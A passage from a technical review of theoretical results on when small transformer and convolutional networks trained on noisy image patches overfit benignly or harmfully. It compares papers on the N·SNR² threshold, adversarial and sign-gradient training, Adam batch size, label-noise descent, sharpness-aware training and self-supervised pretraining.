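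A delay in attention may still matter in networks that also have to learn v. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer with a feedforward network on a sequence task and proves that zero test error requires attention to concentrate on the informative positions. In this transformer, the feedforward network memorises the training set first, which leaves attention with almost no gradient for a long time. The simplified transformers of the patch model have no separate feedforward network that could memorise the training set in this way.

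### Error bounds for each phase

In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study a network close to that of Jiang and colleagues. They train the query, key and value matrices together with the output layer on two-patch images, and allow labels to be flipped at any rate p below one half. Their two theorems use the familiar conditions, N·SNR² = Ω(1) for benign overfitting and 1/(N·SNR²) = Ω(1) for harmful overfitting, and give a separate bound for each of three phases of training.

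In the benign case, the bound for the first phase is p plus a constant, which is no real restriction. In the second phase, when attention moves to the signal, it becomes

p + exp(C − C′·η⁴‖μ‖⁸·SNR²·(t − T₁)²(t − T₁ − 1)²)

where T₁ is the end of the first phase and C and C′ are positive constants. At t = T₁ this exceeds 1, so it says nothing yet, but it then falls very fast towards p. The third phase has a bound of the same type, and there the training loss converges as well.

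In the harmful case, the final bound is

(1 − p)·log((1 + 2e^(1/2))/(1 + e^(1/2))) + p·log(2 + e^(−1/2))

which runs from about 0.48 at p = 0 to 0.72 at p = 1/2. Although the paper uses one symbol for both, this is a bound on the average logistic loss, while the benign theorem bounds the fraction of misclassified images. The two theorems therefore do not show that either quantity changes from small to large.

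As in the theorem of Jiang and colleagues, when all labels are correct, a network can have a loss above 0.48 without making any mistakes, so this loss does not determine the test error. At p = 1/2 the labels are random, and no network could have an expected loss below 0.69.

The data definition, as printed, bases the choice of signal patch on the observed label, after any flip. Every image then contains the signal that matches its label, so the data are exactly the same as with p = 0. This is probably a slip, since the rest of the paper treats flipped labels as wrong, but it is unclear which data the proofs cover. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also incorrectly describe Magen and colleagues as working without label noise.

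### Why the thresholds seem to conflict

The results differ in what training can change and in what they bound.

| Network | What training changes | Label noise | Quantity bounded | SNR range called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, activation max(0, z)^q with q > 2 (Cao and colleagues) | filters | none | test loss | N·SNR^q large |
| Convolutional, ReLU (Kou and colleagues) | filters | small fraction | test error | N·d·SNR⁴ large, N·SNR² small |
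| Attention layer (Jiang and colleagues) | queries, keys, values | none | test loss | N·SNR² above a constant |
| Attention with one query vector (Magen and colleagues) | v and q | small fraction | test error | N·SNR² above a constant |
| Attention with fixed v (Sakamoto and Sato) | attention only | small fraction | test error | SNR² from d^(−1/4) to well below 1/N |
| Attention and output layer (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) | queries, keys, values, output layer | any rate below 1/2, if the definition is a slip | test error if benign, test loss if harmful | N·SNR² above a constant |

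In the second row, N·SNR² is small by assumption, because Kou and colleagues require d to exceed a large multiple of N‖μ‖²/σ_p². Their condition for benign overfitting is the same as N·SNR² > √(N/d). Apart from constants, their benign range is therefore

√(N/d) < N·SNR² < 1

and it lies entirely on the side that Jiang and colleagues call harmful.

The thresholds are compared on one axis below for N = 100 and d = 10¹², with all constants and logarithms set to 1. The column for Magen and colleagues shows the max-margin solution for two patches.

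| SNR | N·SNR² | Kou and colleagues | Sakamoto and Sato | Magen and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues; Zhang, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.0003 | below 0.00001 | harmful | harmful (remark only) | harmful | large test loss |
| 0.0003 to 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | benign | harmful (remark only) | harmful | large test loss |
| 0.001 to 0.03 | 0.0001 to 0.1 | benign | not covered | harmful | large test loss |
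| 0.03 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | benign | benign | harmful | large test loss |
| above 0.1 | above 1 | not covered | generalises, flipped labels not fitted | benign | benign |

The network of Cao and colleagues would have its threshold at an SNR of about 0.22 for q = 3 and 0.32 for q = 4. The "large test loss" entries apply the theorems somewhat outside their conditions. Both theorems require d to be at least of order N⁴/(ε⁴·SNR⁴). When N·SNR² is below 1, this is more than N⁶/ε⁴, which is 10¹²/ε⁴ here, or 10²⁰ for a target training loss of ε = 0.01.

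Two differences between the results explain most of the apparent disagreement between the columns at an SNR of 0.05, where N·SNR² is 0.25. The last column concerns test loss, which can be large while the test error is small. Sakamoto and Sato also start from a v that already separates the classes, so their network does not have to learn the signal's direction from 100 images.

That leaves Kou and colleagues against Magen and colleagues, who both bound test error and reach opposite conclusions. Here the networks really do differ, because attention can discard the signal. Leave the flipped labels aside and suppose that attention gives the signal patch a share a of the weight in every training image of two patches. For a v of length 1, the square of the largest possible margin is then

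a²‖μ‖²/2 + (1 − a)²σ_p²d/N

This expression is largest at either a = 0 or a = 1. When N·SNR² is below 2, the maximum is at a = 0, where attention gives the signal no weight. The best v then consists of memorised noise and has no component along μ₊ or μ₋, however large d is. A convolutional network has to weight both patches equally (a = 1/2), so it still learns a little of the signal while it memorises noise. In 10¹² dimensions the memorised noise barely affects new images, so this small signal component is enough to classify them.

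## Does the training method change the condition?

The condition for generalisation depends on the training method as well as on the data and the network. Under plain gradient descent, the product N·SNR² comes from the squared lengths of the patches and the number of images that share the signal. Other training methods change the effect of one or both of these factors, or limit memorisation in some other way. The results below on adversarial training and sign gradient descent are for transformers, while those on small batches and weight decay, label-noise gradient descent and sharpness-aware training are only for convolutional networks.

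### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training trains the network on such images. Zhang and colleagues let an attacker move every patch of an image by a vector of length at most τ, the perturbation budget. At each step, the attacker chooses the permitted changes that raise the loss most, and gradient descent updates the weights on the altered images. The robust training loss is the average loss on these images. The robust test error is the fraction of new images that the attacker can get the network to misclassify, and the clean test error is the fraction that the network misclassifies without an attacker.

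The network is the one Jiang and colleagues use, and all labels are correct. The outcome depends on how τ compares with the signal length and with d_h, the width of the query and key vectors. In the table, T is Θ(1/(ηε‖μ‖²‖w_O‖²)) steps, the same order as in ordinary training.

| Budget τ | Attention | Condition on N·SNR² | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to order ‖μ‖/log d_h | learns to favour the signal | at least of order 1 | T |
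| well above ‖μ‖/log d_h, up to order ‖μ‖ | stays close to 1/M | at least of order 1/ε | M·T |
| at least ‖μ‖ | irrelevant | none: every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.25 | – |

In the first two rows, the robust training loss falls to ε with probability at least 1 − 1/d, and the errors satisfy

clean test error ≤ exp(−C·d·SNR²)

robust test error ≤ exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C. Since d·SNR² equals ‖μ‖²/σ_p², the second exponent is C·(‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ_p². The attacker in effect shortens the signal by τ, and the network errs when the noise outweighs what is left. At τ = 0.2‖μ‖, the exponent shrinks to 64 per cent of its clean value, so a clean bound of 0.01 per cent becomes a robust bound of about 0.28 per cent.

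The logarithm in the first row probably reflects the gap between the attention scores of signal and noise. After ordinary training, the weight on a noise patch is of order N/√d_h, so this gap is of order log d_h. An attacker who changes the signal patch by a fraction τ/‖μ‖ can change the gap by roughly the same fraction, so the change stays bounded if τ is at most of order ‖μ‖/log d_h. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this range, the attacker can change an attention weight by a factor of at most e/2, or about 1.36.

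With a larger budget, the perturbations cancel the difference between the updates for signal and noise scores. Attention then stays uniform and the network acts as a linear classifier. Training takes M times as long because the signal patch receives only 1/M of the attention instead of nearly all of it.

The stricter condition in the second row raises the requirement a hundredfold for ε = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for the advantage of attention, but the factor 1/ε may come from the proof. If the value score of a noise patch kept growing at its early speed under uniform attention, it would reach 1/(2ε·N·SNR²) after M/(ηε‖μ‖²) steps (with w_O of length 1), which is small only if N·SNR² is well above 1/ε. However, the flattening of the loss slows signal and noise alike. In ordinary training with attention frozen at 1/16 and no especially strong noise patch, the signal's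 share of the output on a training image is

N·SNR² / (N·SNR² + 30)

whatever the value of ε. The theorem gives sufficient conditions and does not prove that the network fails below them.

The upper end of the second row also needs a small constant. The two signals are √2·‖μ‖ apart, so an attacker with a budget of 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to the point halfway between them. The two classes then look identical, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 0.5. This bound is stronger than the 0.25 in the table and applies at a smaller budget. The error bounds above therefore cannot hold for budgets between 0.71‖μ‖ and ‖μ‖.

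For a network with uniform attention, the limit is lower still. By changing all M patches, the attacker can lower the output by τ‖v‖, while the signal contributes at most ‖μ‖‖v‖/(M√2) for at least one class. With 16 patches, the attacker outweighs the signal once τ exceeds about 4.4 per cent of ‖μ‖. This makes the middle range very narrow. Ignoring other constants, 4.4 per cent of ‖μ‖ is above ‖μ‖/log d_h only if d_h exceeds several billion. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which treats M as a constant.

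### Sign gradient descent

Practitioners usually train transformers with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so all weights move by similar amounts. Sign gradient descent is a simple stand-in for Adam in which every weight moves by exactly η in the direction that lowers the loss, however steep the loss is. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyses sign gradient descent for a transformer with trainable queries, keys and values.

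This method changes both sources of N·SNR². The factor N disappears, because the sign of a gradient is the same whether one image or a thousand contribute to it. The squared length of a patch gives way to the sum of the absolute values of its entries, since each weight moves by the same amount. Li and colleagues put the whole signal into one coordinate and give each noise patch only s non-zero entries, at random positions. They choose s so small that noise patches from different images almost never share a coordinate. Up to a common constant, one step then changes the inner products with v by

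signal: η‖μ‖

noise patch: about 0.8·ησ_p·s

Suppose N = 20, ‖μ‖ = 10, σ_p = 0.5 and s = 100. The noise patches have length 5. With this length in the SNR, N·SNR² is 80, and plain gradient descent initially learns the signal 80 times as fast as any noise patch. Under sign gradient descent, the signal's inner product changes by 10η per step and a noise patch's by 40η, so the noise is learned four times as fast. If the same signal were spread evenly over 100 coordinates instead of one, its entries would sum to 100, so its inner product would change by 100η per step and it would be learned faster than the noise. Plain gradient descent would learn both versions of the signal at the same rate.

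Li and colleagues prove that when the noise is very strong, sign gradient descent reaches a training loss of ε within order log(1/ε)/(ησ_p·s) steps, while the test loss stays of constant order. The steps of sign gradient descent don't shrink as the loss flattens, so reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the number of steps, whereas plain gradient descent would need a hundred times as many. The fast fit comes from memorisation, as v learns the noise patches and both the signal query and the noise query in a training image end up putting almost all their attention weight on the noise patch.

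As attention moves towards this state, the value scores of the noise patches grow first. Then each entry of a noise patch's query takes the same sign as the matching entry of its key, which raises the patch's attention score with itself. In a simulation with 2,000 such pairs of entries, 1,035 agreed in sign at the start and 1,967 after ten steps. The signal query then turns towards the keys of the noise patches, and each of its entries takes the sign that most of those keys have in that entry. All attention weights were still near one half after 40 steps. The noise query's weight on the signal then fell exponentially, and the signal query shifted later.

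The theorem alone does not show that sign gradient descent has a worse threshold. Its assumptions make each noise patch at least of order N² times as long as the signal, so N·SNR² is at most of order 1/N³, and plain gradient descent would not meet its own condition either. The evidence for a difference comes from experiments on noisy MNIST images, where plain gradient descent had a lower test loss than both sign gradient descent and Adam at every noise level. The theorem also concerns test loss rather than test error, which Li and colleagues note depends on the scale of the random initial weights.

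### Batch size and weight decay in Adam

A result for convolutional networks shows a clearer difference between training methods. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two-patch images in which the noise patch has a smaller Euclidean norm than the signal, so N·SNR² is large. But the noise has many small entries, whose combined magnitude exceeds that of the signal's single entry. The noise patch also contains a faint copy of the signal with the wrong sign. Earlier work had shown that, on nearly the same data, plain gradient descent learns the signal, while full-batch Adam, which uses the whole training set at every step, fails.

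Tang and colleagues prove that whether Adam generalises depends on the batch size B, the number of images in each step. Their network uses the activation max(0, z)^q with q at least 3. If B is a constant fraction of the number of training images N, Adam fits every training image but has a test error of at least 1/2 − o(1), no better than chance. If the number of batches N/B exceeds a logarithmic threshold, Adam still fits every training image, and its test error tends to zero.

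Small batches restore the advantage that the signal loses when updates depend only on signs. With N = 10,000 and B = 100, one pass through the data takes 100 steps. The signal appears in every batch, so all 100 steps reinforce it, whereas a given noise patch appears in only one batch. Between appearances, weight decay shrinks what the network has memorised of that patch.

The weight decay strength λ has to suit the training method. Adam adds the decay to the gradient before rescaling the step, so a strong decay can determine the step's direction. The network gets stuck near its starting point if λ is far above σ₀^(q−2), where σ₀ is the scale of the initial weights. AdamW, a common variant, shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step. In the small-batch theorem, AdamW works with λ from min(B²/N, 1) up to constant order, ignoring logarithms.

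Two standard convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Test error rose sharply above a critical batch size with both Adam and AdamW. At a batch size of 16, Adam's error jumped for λ above 0.05, while AdamW still worked well at 0.5. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some modern vision networks succeed with large batches, contrary to their prediction, and suggest that architecture and normalisation may explain this.

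### Label-noise gradient descent

Flipping labels at random during training can help a convolutional network learn a weak signal. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025), Huang, Han and colleagues flip each label with a small probability p, drawing new flips at every step. The training set itself has only correct labels, unlike the earlier data with permanently wrong labels. The network uses the activation max(0, z)², the case q = 2 that the theorems of Cao and colleagues and Kou and colleagues do not cover.

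Both theorems assume that the SNR is at most of order 1/√N, up to logarithmic factors, so N·SNR² is small. Plain gradient descent then drives the training loss below any ε but has a test error of at least 0.24. With random flips, the training loss stays of constant order, and the test error is at most

2·exp(−C·d/N²)

for some constant C. The network thus classifies new images well without fitting its training set closely, so this is not benign overfitting.

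The flips limit memorisation because they push back hardest on the images that the network fits best. Let z be the output on a training image, counted as positive in the direction of the true label. The true label pulls z upwards with strength 1/(1 + e^z), and a flipped label pulls it downwards with strength 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On average, the two balance at

z = log((1 − p)/p)

which is about 2.2 for p = 0.1. Plain gradient descent has no such balance point and keeps increasing z.

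The signal receives the same pulls, so it is less obvious why it keeps growing. Averaging over images partly explains this. With this activation, each step multiplies a coefficient by some factor. Suppose a noise coefficient rises by 10 per cent in each of nine steps and falls by 60 per cent in the tenth, when its image has a flipped label. The average change is a 3 per cent rise, but the coefficient ends at 1.1⁹ × 0.4, or about 94 per cent of its starting value. The signal coefficient responds to all N images at once, and about the same share of them has flipped labels in every step. It therefore avoids these large swings and grows steadily, at a rate proportional to the 3 per cent average.

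This explanation implies that the benefit shrinks with the step size η, because the swings have less effect when every step is tiny. But the theorem allows arbitrarily small steps, with a training time proportional to 1/η. Either something else sustains the signal, or the stated training time is too short for very small steps.

The main simulation used N = 200, d = 2,000, p = 0.1 and an SNR of about 0.09. Its step size was η = 0.5, while the theorem's upper limit on the step size for such data is about 0.002 even before logarithmic factors. Plain gradient descent reached a training loss near zero but did poorly on new images. With random label flips, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 while test accuracy rose steadily. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on part of CIFAR-10 after adding noise to the fine detail of the images. Label flips improved test accuracy, and the improvement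 was larger when more noise was added to the images.

### Sharpness-aware training

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) analyses this method for the ReLU convolutional network, with a small fraction of labels permanently flipped.

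The temporary move stops filters from memorising noise. Suppose a filter responds to the noise patch ξ of a training image and thereby helps to fit that image's label. Moving the filter away from ξ raises the loss, so the temporary move goes in that direction. If the distance is right, the filter's inner product with ξ becomes negative and ReLU returns zero. The noise patch then contributes nothing to the filter's gradient at the new position, so the filter stops memorising the patch, while its signal coefficient still grows to order one.

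Ordinary training in small batches brings the test error close to the flip rate p if N‖μ‖⁴ exceeds a constant times M⁴σ_p⁴d. This is the condition of Kou and colleagues extended to M patches, with the same noise vector in every noise patch of an image. Sharpness-aware training followed by ordinary training needs only a signal length of order Mσ_p, up to logarithmic factors:

| Method | Signal length needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
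|---|---|
| Ordinary training in small batches | Mσ_p·(d/N)^(1/4) |
| Sharpness-aware, then ordinary training | Mσ_p |

For N = 20 and d = 200,000, ordinary training needs a signal ten times as long as the sharpness-aware method does, but the sharpness-aware method computes two gradients per step. Huang and colleagues point out that random label flips avoid the extra computation and do not need this minimum signal length.

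Sharpness-aware training does not suppress memorisation of training images that the network has to forget. Tang and Khanna (2025) study this case with the same data model in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*. Training lowers the loss on the images to keep and raises it on the images to forget. For an image to forget, the temporary move therefore pushes the filter towards the noise patch instead of away from it. The filter stays active, and the network fits that image's noise about as much as it would under ordinary training. Sharpness-aware training still suppresses memorisation of the images to keep.

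### Would the convolutional results carry over to attention?

Sharpness-aware training works here by switching off ReLU filters, and the transformer of Jiang and colleagues has no ReLU between the patches and the output. Temporarily changing the weights could lower a noise patch's value score, but the patch would still contribute to the gradient for v as long as it received some attention, so any protection from noise would have to come from a shift in attention.

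Label-noise gradient descent depends on coefficients that grow by multiplication. In the transformer, each step adds a multiple of a patch to v. With fixed attention weights, the swings would therefore not hold back a noise patch in the same way. Attention makes a patch's growth depend on its current value score, which might restore part of the effect, but Huang and colleagues do not analyse this case.

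The argument about batch size is more likely to carry over to the transformer, since it relies mainly on how often a patch appears in a batch. With small-batch sign gradient descent, the signal would again gain in nearly every step, while each noise patch would get a direct push only once per pass through the data.

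## How much depends on the simplified patches?

The transformer theorems assume very unusual images. Every image of a class contains the same signal vector, the noise is orthogonal to it, one noise patch is far stronger than the others, and each patch has an enormous number of coordinates. Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions, though rarely several at once. Under some of these changes, the condition for generalisation still depends on N·SNR², but the threshold can shift by orders of magnitude. In richer models, other quantities replace N·SNR².

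### An identical signal in every image

In the proof of Jiang and colleagues, all images of a class contain an identical signal, so they share one query, one key and one value score, which each of those images helps to update. The identical signal also makes the task trivial for a program that compares patches. Among any three training images, two belong to the same class and so share one vector exactly, whereas two noise patches practically never match. The program can find the shared vector and classify a new image by checking whether it contains that vector, so three correctly labelled images are enough at any positive SNR.

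At an SNR of 0.01, N·SNR² reaches 1 only with 10,000 images. So the condition describes what gradient descent does with this network, and is a poor guide to how much information the images contain.

The same holds, in a weaker form, if the signal patch does not repeat exactly but also carries noise as strong as the noise in the other patches. One rule uses equal attention weights and sets v to the sum of all training patches, each multiplied by its image's label. On a new image, before dividing by M, the signal contributes about N‖μ‖²/2 and the noise about Mσ_p²√(Nd), with either sign. For N = 100, M = 16, d = 10⁸ and an SNR of 0.03, this rule misclassifies about one new image in 400, although N·SNR² is only 0.09. Gradient descent first moves v in roughly this direction. In the harmful case, later steps mostly add memorised noise, which keeps the test loss high.

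*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports a related gap for a regression task in which one patch at a random position determines the answer. With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible error. With a finite training set, it doesn't reach that error but still beats a version of attention without the softmax.

### Noise that overlaps with the signal

A clean signal patch has another effect, which matters more for attention. If all the attention goes to that patch, no noise enters v at all. If the signal patch is noisy, attention can't separate the two, and v memorises the noise inside the signal patch. With perfect attention throughout training, the signal's share of the output on a training image would be about

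N·SNR² / (N·SNR² + 2)

As with frozen attention, a new image retains only about this share, so at N·SNR² = 2 and a training loss of 0.01, the test loss is about 0.1. Here N·SNR² determines the test loss even for a network that always attends to the right patch. The signal patches in Sakamoto and Sato's model do carry noise, but v is fixed in their network, so it can't memorise that noise.

Requiring the noise to be orthogonal to the signals also simplifies the proof, by ensuring that noise patches never push the signal's value score in the wrong direction. Jiang and colleagues drop this requirement in their simulations and draw the noise from an ordinary Gaussian distribution. At the lowest SNR, the strong noise patch has a typical component of 4 along each signal direction, while the signal's length is about 1. Even the ideal direction v = μ₊ − μ₋ with equal attention weights would then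 misclassify about 43 per cent of new images. Some of the high test loss at the low-SNR end must therefore come from overlap between noise and signal, which the theorem excludes.

### The one strong noise patch

Jiang and colleagues name the strong noise patch as a limitation because their proof technique relies heavily on it. In the harmful case, the patch gives attention a clear target in every training image. Without it, M − 1 noise patches would be equally strong, and a proof would have to track how small random differences at the start determine which one receives the most attention.

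The benign case seems not to need the strong-patch assumption. Zhang and colleagues state their data model without a strong patch, and their theorem on adversarial training allows an arbitrarily weak attacker, so it effectively also covers ordinary training. But they prove no matching result for low N·SNR², so that half of the "sharp" separation still depends on the strong patch.

Judging by the starting speeds, the strong patch also raises the transition threshold for N·SNR² from 2 to 800 when there are 16 patches.

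### How large the network would have to be

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues requires, up to constants and logarithms, a query width of

d_h = N²·max(SNR⁴, SNR⁻⁴)/ε²

and a patch dimension of d = N²·d_h/ε². The width lets attention settle on the signal before the loss falls, and the dimension keeps the noise patches nearly perpendicular.

For N = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and an SNR of 1, the width is 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ and the patch dimension is 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰. The query matrix alone would have 10³⁰ entries. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, represents each patch with 768 numbers. An SNR of 1 is the most favourable case; at 0.1, the width and patch dimension are each 10,000 times larger. Zhang and colleagues keep the same requirements.

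Other theorems about attention need less:

| Result | Required patch dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms | Value for N = 1,000, SNR = 1, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | N⁴·max(SNR⁴, SNR⁻⁴)/ε⁴ | 10²⁰ |
| Sakamoto and Sato, with σ_p = 1 | N·‖μ‖^(4/3) | 10⁹ |
| Magen and colleagues, max-margin solution | N² | 10⁶ |

Even the mildest of these conditions is far from practice. With 768 coordinates, d exceeds N² only when the training set has at most 27 images. The conclusions may still hold at ordinary sizes, and the simulations with d = 1024 suggest that some of them do, but the theorems don't explain why.

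### Many patches instead of a few

The theorems also assume that the number of patches, M, stays constant as the problem grows, whereas a standard 224 × 224 image has 196 patches. Jiang and colleagues write that extending the result to a growing M is easy, but doing so would change the condition because their proof requires N·SNR² to exceed 1,500M³, which would no longer be constant.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies large M directly. In its data, images of one class contain a weak signal in a few randomly placed patches, and images of the other class contain only noise. The paper's example is a scan with or without a small lesion. The noise has σ_p = 1 and covers every patch, including those with the signal.

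Suppose the classifier has the best possible weights, so that no learning is involved. With one signal patch, a linear classifier that averages all patches needs a signal vector much longer than √M. A single attention layer needs one only slightly longer than √(2·log M), which is the typical size of the largest of M random Gaussian numbers. If the query points along the signal, each noise patch gets a random score, and a signal longer than √(2·log M) scores higher than all of them. A sharply tuned softmax can then put nearly all its weight on the signal patch.

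For 196 patches, √M is 14 and √(2·log M) is about 3.2, though these results are for large M and so give only a rough idea of the difference. With equally common classes, averaging the patches gives an error of about 31 per cent at a signal length of 14 and about 45 per cent at 3.2. In patches of 768 numbers, a length of 3.2 is an SNR of 0.12. Replacing the softmax with a function that treats each patch separately removes the advantage over averaging, because noise patches then keep a fixed share of the total however strong the signal patch is.

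Barnfield and colleagues then analyse training, now with M fixed and with N and d growing in proportion. After one gradient step from zero, they know the exact angle between v and the signal. If half of the images contain the signal, in one patch each, their formula becomes

cos² = x/(1 + x), with x = N·SNR²/(4M)

where N counts the images used for that step. So N·SNR² reappears although the signal is noisy, its position is random and d is no larger than N. It now comes with an explicit factor of 1/M, and the alignment improves smoothly instead of changing at a threshold. With 196 patches, v reaches an angle of 45 degrees at N·SNR² = 784.

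A second step turns the query towards the signal, and the angle between them shrinks as N/d grows. Images without the signal can turn the query the wrong way. In these images, a patch with a high value score pushes the output towards the wrong class, so training moves the query away from the direction v has just learned. Barnfield and colleagues give an explicit condition for which effect is stronger, and a suitable step size for the classifier's constant term prevents the query from turning the wrong way. Training attention on one half of the data and refitting v on the other makes the exact calculation possible, but differs from ordinary joint training.

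### Backgrounds that repeat

In real photographs, background patches such as grass and sky recur across many images, so they are not fresh random vectors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Shallow Vision Transformers*, model this by making every patch a slightly distorted copy of one of P fixed patterns, at a distance of at most τ from it. Only two patterns matter for the label, and they determine it by majority vote. An image belongs to class +1 if it has more copies of the first pattern than of the second, so it may also contain confusing patches from the other class.

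Their network has one attention layer followed by a small ReLU network. Mini-batch gradient descent trains it on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(X)). Let α be the average fraction of patches that show the correct class pattern. Li and colleagues prove that the test loss reaches exactly zero if N is at least of order

1/(α − c(σ + τ))²

for some constant c, where σ measures how far the initial value vectors are from an ideal arrangement. (A further term, which is tiny for small step sizes, is left out here.) If the attention weights stay untrained, the bound becomes 1/(α(α − σ − τ))², up to constants. With α = 0.1 and negligible errors, that is 100 images with trained attention and 10,000 without. With one relevant patch in 196, it is about 38,000 and 1.5 billion. But the bound then requires σ + τ to be below about 0.005, up to the constant c, so it tolerates very little noise when the relevant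 patches are rare.

Attention also provably becomes sparse. The total weight on relevant patches approaches 1, up to a small term that depends on the step size, and the remainder shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. This holds with no especially strong noise patch and with recurring backgrounds.

The theorem assumes, however, that the initial weights already turn the P patterns into nearly perpendicular queries, keys and values, and that each class pattern's query roughly matches its own key. This resembles a pretrained model more than a random start. It removes much of the difficulty that Jiang and colleagues handle in their first stage, when attention could still concentrate on the wrong patch. The hidden layer needs only about P²·log N neurons, or roughly 170 for P = 5 patterns and N = 1,000 images, ignoring constants.

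Both sample sizes are sufficient, but there is no proof that fewer images would fail. Li and colleagues acknowledge that one can't strictly compare such bounds, but argue that the comparison is fair because they derived both in the same way. Their simulations support the comparison. With d = 10 and five patterns, the number of images needed grew roughly like 1/α² with trained attention and like 1/α⁴ without. In the runs on α, half of the patches always showed irrelevant patterns, so a smaller α also meant more confusing patches, and the exponents don't measure the effect of α alone.

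### Structure that comes from position

Jiang and colleagues' transformer ignores the order of the patches. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) make the opposite simplification by having attention scores depend only on the positions of two patches, not their content.

Position matters in their data because the M patch positions fall into fixed groups, which are not given to the network. In each image, one randomly chosen group carries the signal y·μ in all its patches. A few scattered patches outside that group contain +μ or −μ at random, and every patch has noise orthogonal to μ. Suppose there are 49 groups of four patches, and each patch outside the signal group has a 10 per cent chance of containing a stray ±μ. The signal group adds 4 to the total in the correct direction, while about 19 stray patches add a random sum of typical size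 4.4. Classifying by the sum over all patches therefore gives the wrong class in roughly 18 per cent of images. A rule based on agreement within a group is nearly perfect, because another group has all four patches pointing to the wrong class in only about 0.03 per cent of images.

Jelassi and colleagues prove that, in their model, any classifier that applies a function to a single weighted sum of the patches has an error of at least 1/8. Their one-layer transformer, which has a polynomial activation after attention, learns both μ and the groups. First v turns towards μ while attention hardly changes. Then the attention weights between positions in the same group grow, and finally v grows again and the loss falls. Value scores also come before attention in the analysis of Jiang and colleagues, although attention has a different role there. The theorem requires a number of images polynomial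 in d but doesn't give the power, so it provides no threshold comparable to N·SNR².

Learning the groups also helps on a second task with the same groups but a new signal vector. If attention stays fixed and gradient descent retrains only v, on the order of a power of log M images are enough. Any algorithm that doesn't know the groups needs at least some fixed power of M images. Because this lower bound holds for every such algorithm, it limits what can be learned from the data, unlike the condition on N·SNR².

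In practice, making attention ignore patch content lowers accuracy surprisingly little. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer with purely positional attention reached 68.9 per cent accuracy, against 71.9 for the ordinary version. But the structure a transformer learns need not match the labelling rule. When Jelassi and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on pure Gaussian patches with a convolutional labelling rule, it reached a low test error without learning the groups of patches in that rule.

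### Pretraining without labels

All the theorems above concern training with labels, but many vision transformers first learn from unlabelled images. In masked pretraining, the network fills in hidden patches from the visible ones. In contrastive pretraining, it learns to represent two altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, compare the two for a one-layer transformer with position embeddings. Their images come in several types, each dividing the patches into one large "global" area and several small "local" areas. All patches in an area share one feature vector, scaled by a random brightness. With 196 patches, for instance, the global area might have about 116 patches and each local area 14.

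Under masked training, every hidden patch learns to attend to the visible patches of its own area, large or small. A local patch may need two phases to do this. Attention is uniform at the start, so most of it goes to the global area, which supplies the wrong content. The network has to reduce that attention before it can learn the local area. Huang and colleagues measure the imbalance by an exponent Δ, and their update rules imply that the network initially reduces attention to the global area faster than it learns the local area, by a factor of order M^Δ. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and the factor is about 5.

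With contrastive training, all patches instead learn to attend to the global area, wherever they are, even when the imbalance is slight. This happens because the global feature already dominates the average over patches, and recognising it is enough to match two versions of an image. Such attention would presumably hurt performance on a later task whose label depended on a local area, but the theorems cover only pretraining. They also assume training on the expected loss, which amounts to unlimited data, so noise memorisation can't occur and no condition on N arises. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) addresses the later task with a general upper bound on classification error in terms of the pretraining loss.

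*The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling* (Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová, 2026) does give a sample-size condition, but for a linear network without attention. Each data point is a multiple of one shared vector plus independent noise, whose strength differs between coordinates. An ordinary linear autoencoder, which reconstructs the whole input, finds the direction of greatest variance, so it can fit a few very noisy coordinates instead of the shared vector. Only the shared vector creates correlations between coordinates, so the visible coordinates don't help to predict the noise in a hidden one. Masking therefore removes the benefit of fitting that noise.

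If all coordinates are equally noisy, masking brings no advantage. Both methods then begin to find the shared vector once N·d·SNR⁴ exceeds 1 in this report's notation, though for the masked version this is predicted by statistical physics, not proved. The same product determines the test error of Kou and colleagues' ReLU convolutional network. For suitably unequal noise, Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that masked training succeeds once N/d exceeds some finite value, while the ordinary autoencoder fails however large that ratio is. The way noise is spread over the coordinates can therefore completely change what an unmasked network learns, even if the overall SNR stays the same.

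## Do experiments show the predicted transition?

In simulations on artificial patches, small attention networks go from failing to succeeding on new images as N and the SNR grow, and the transition occurs roughly along a curve of constant N·SNR². The evidence from real images is much weaker. Nobody knows the SNR of a photograph, so most researchers have added their own noise.

### Two heatmaps with very different constants

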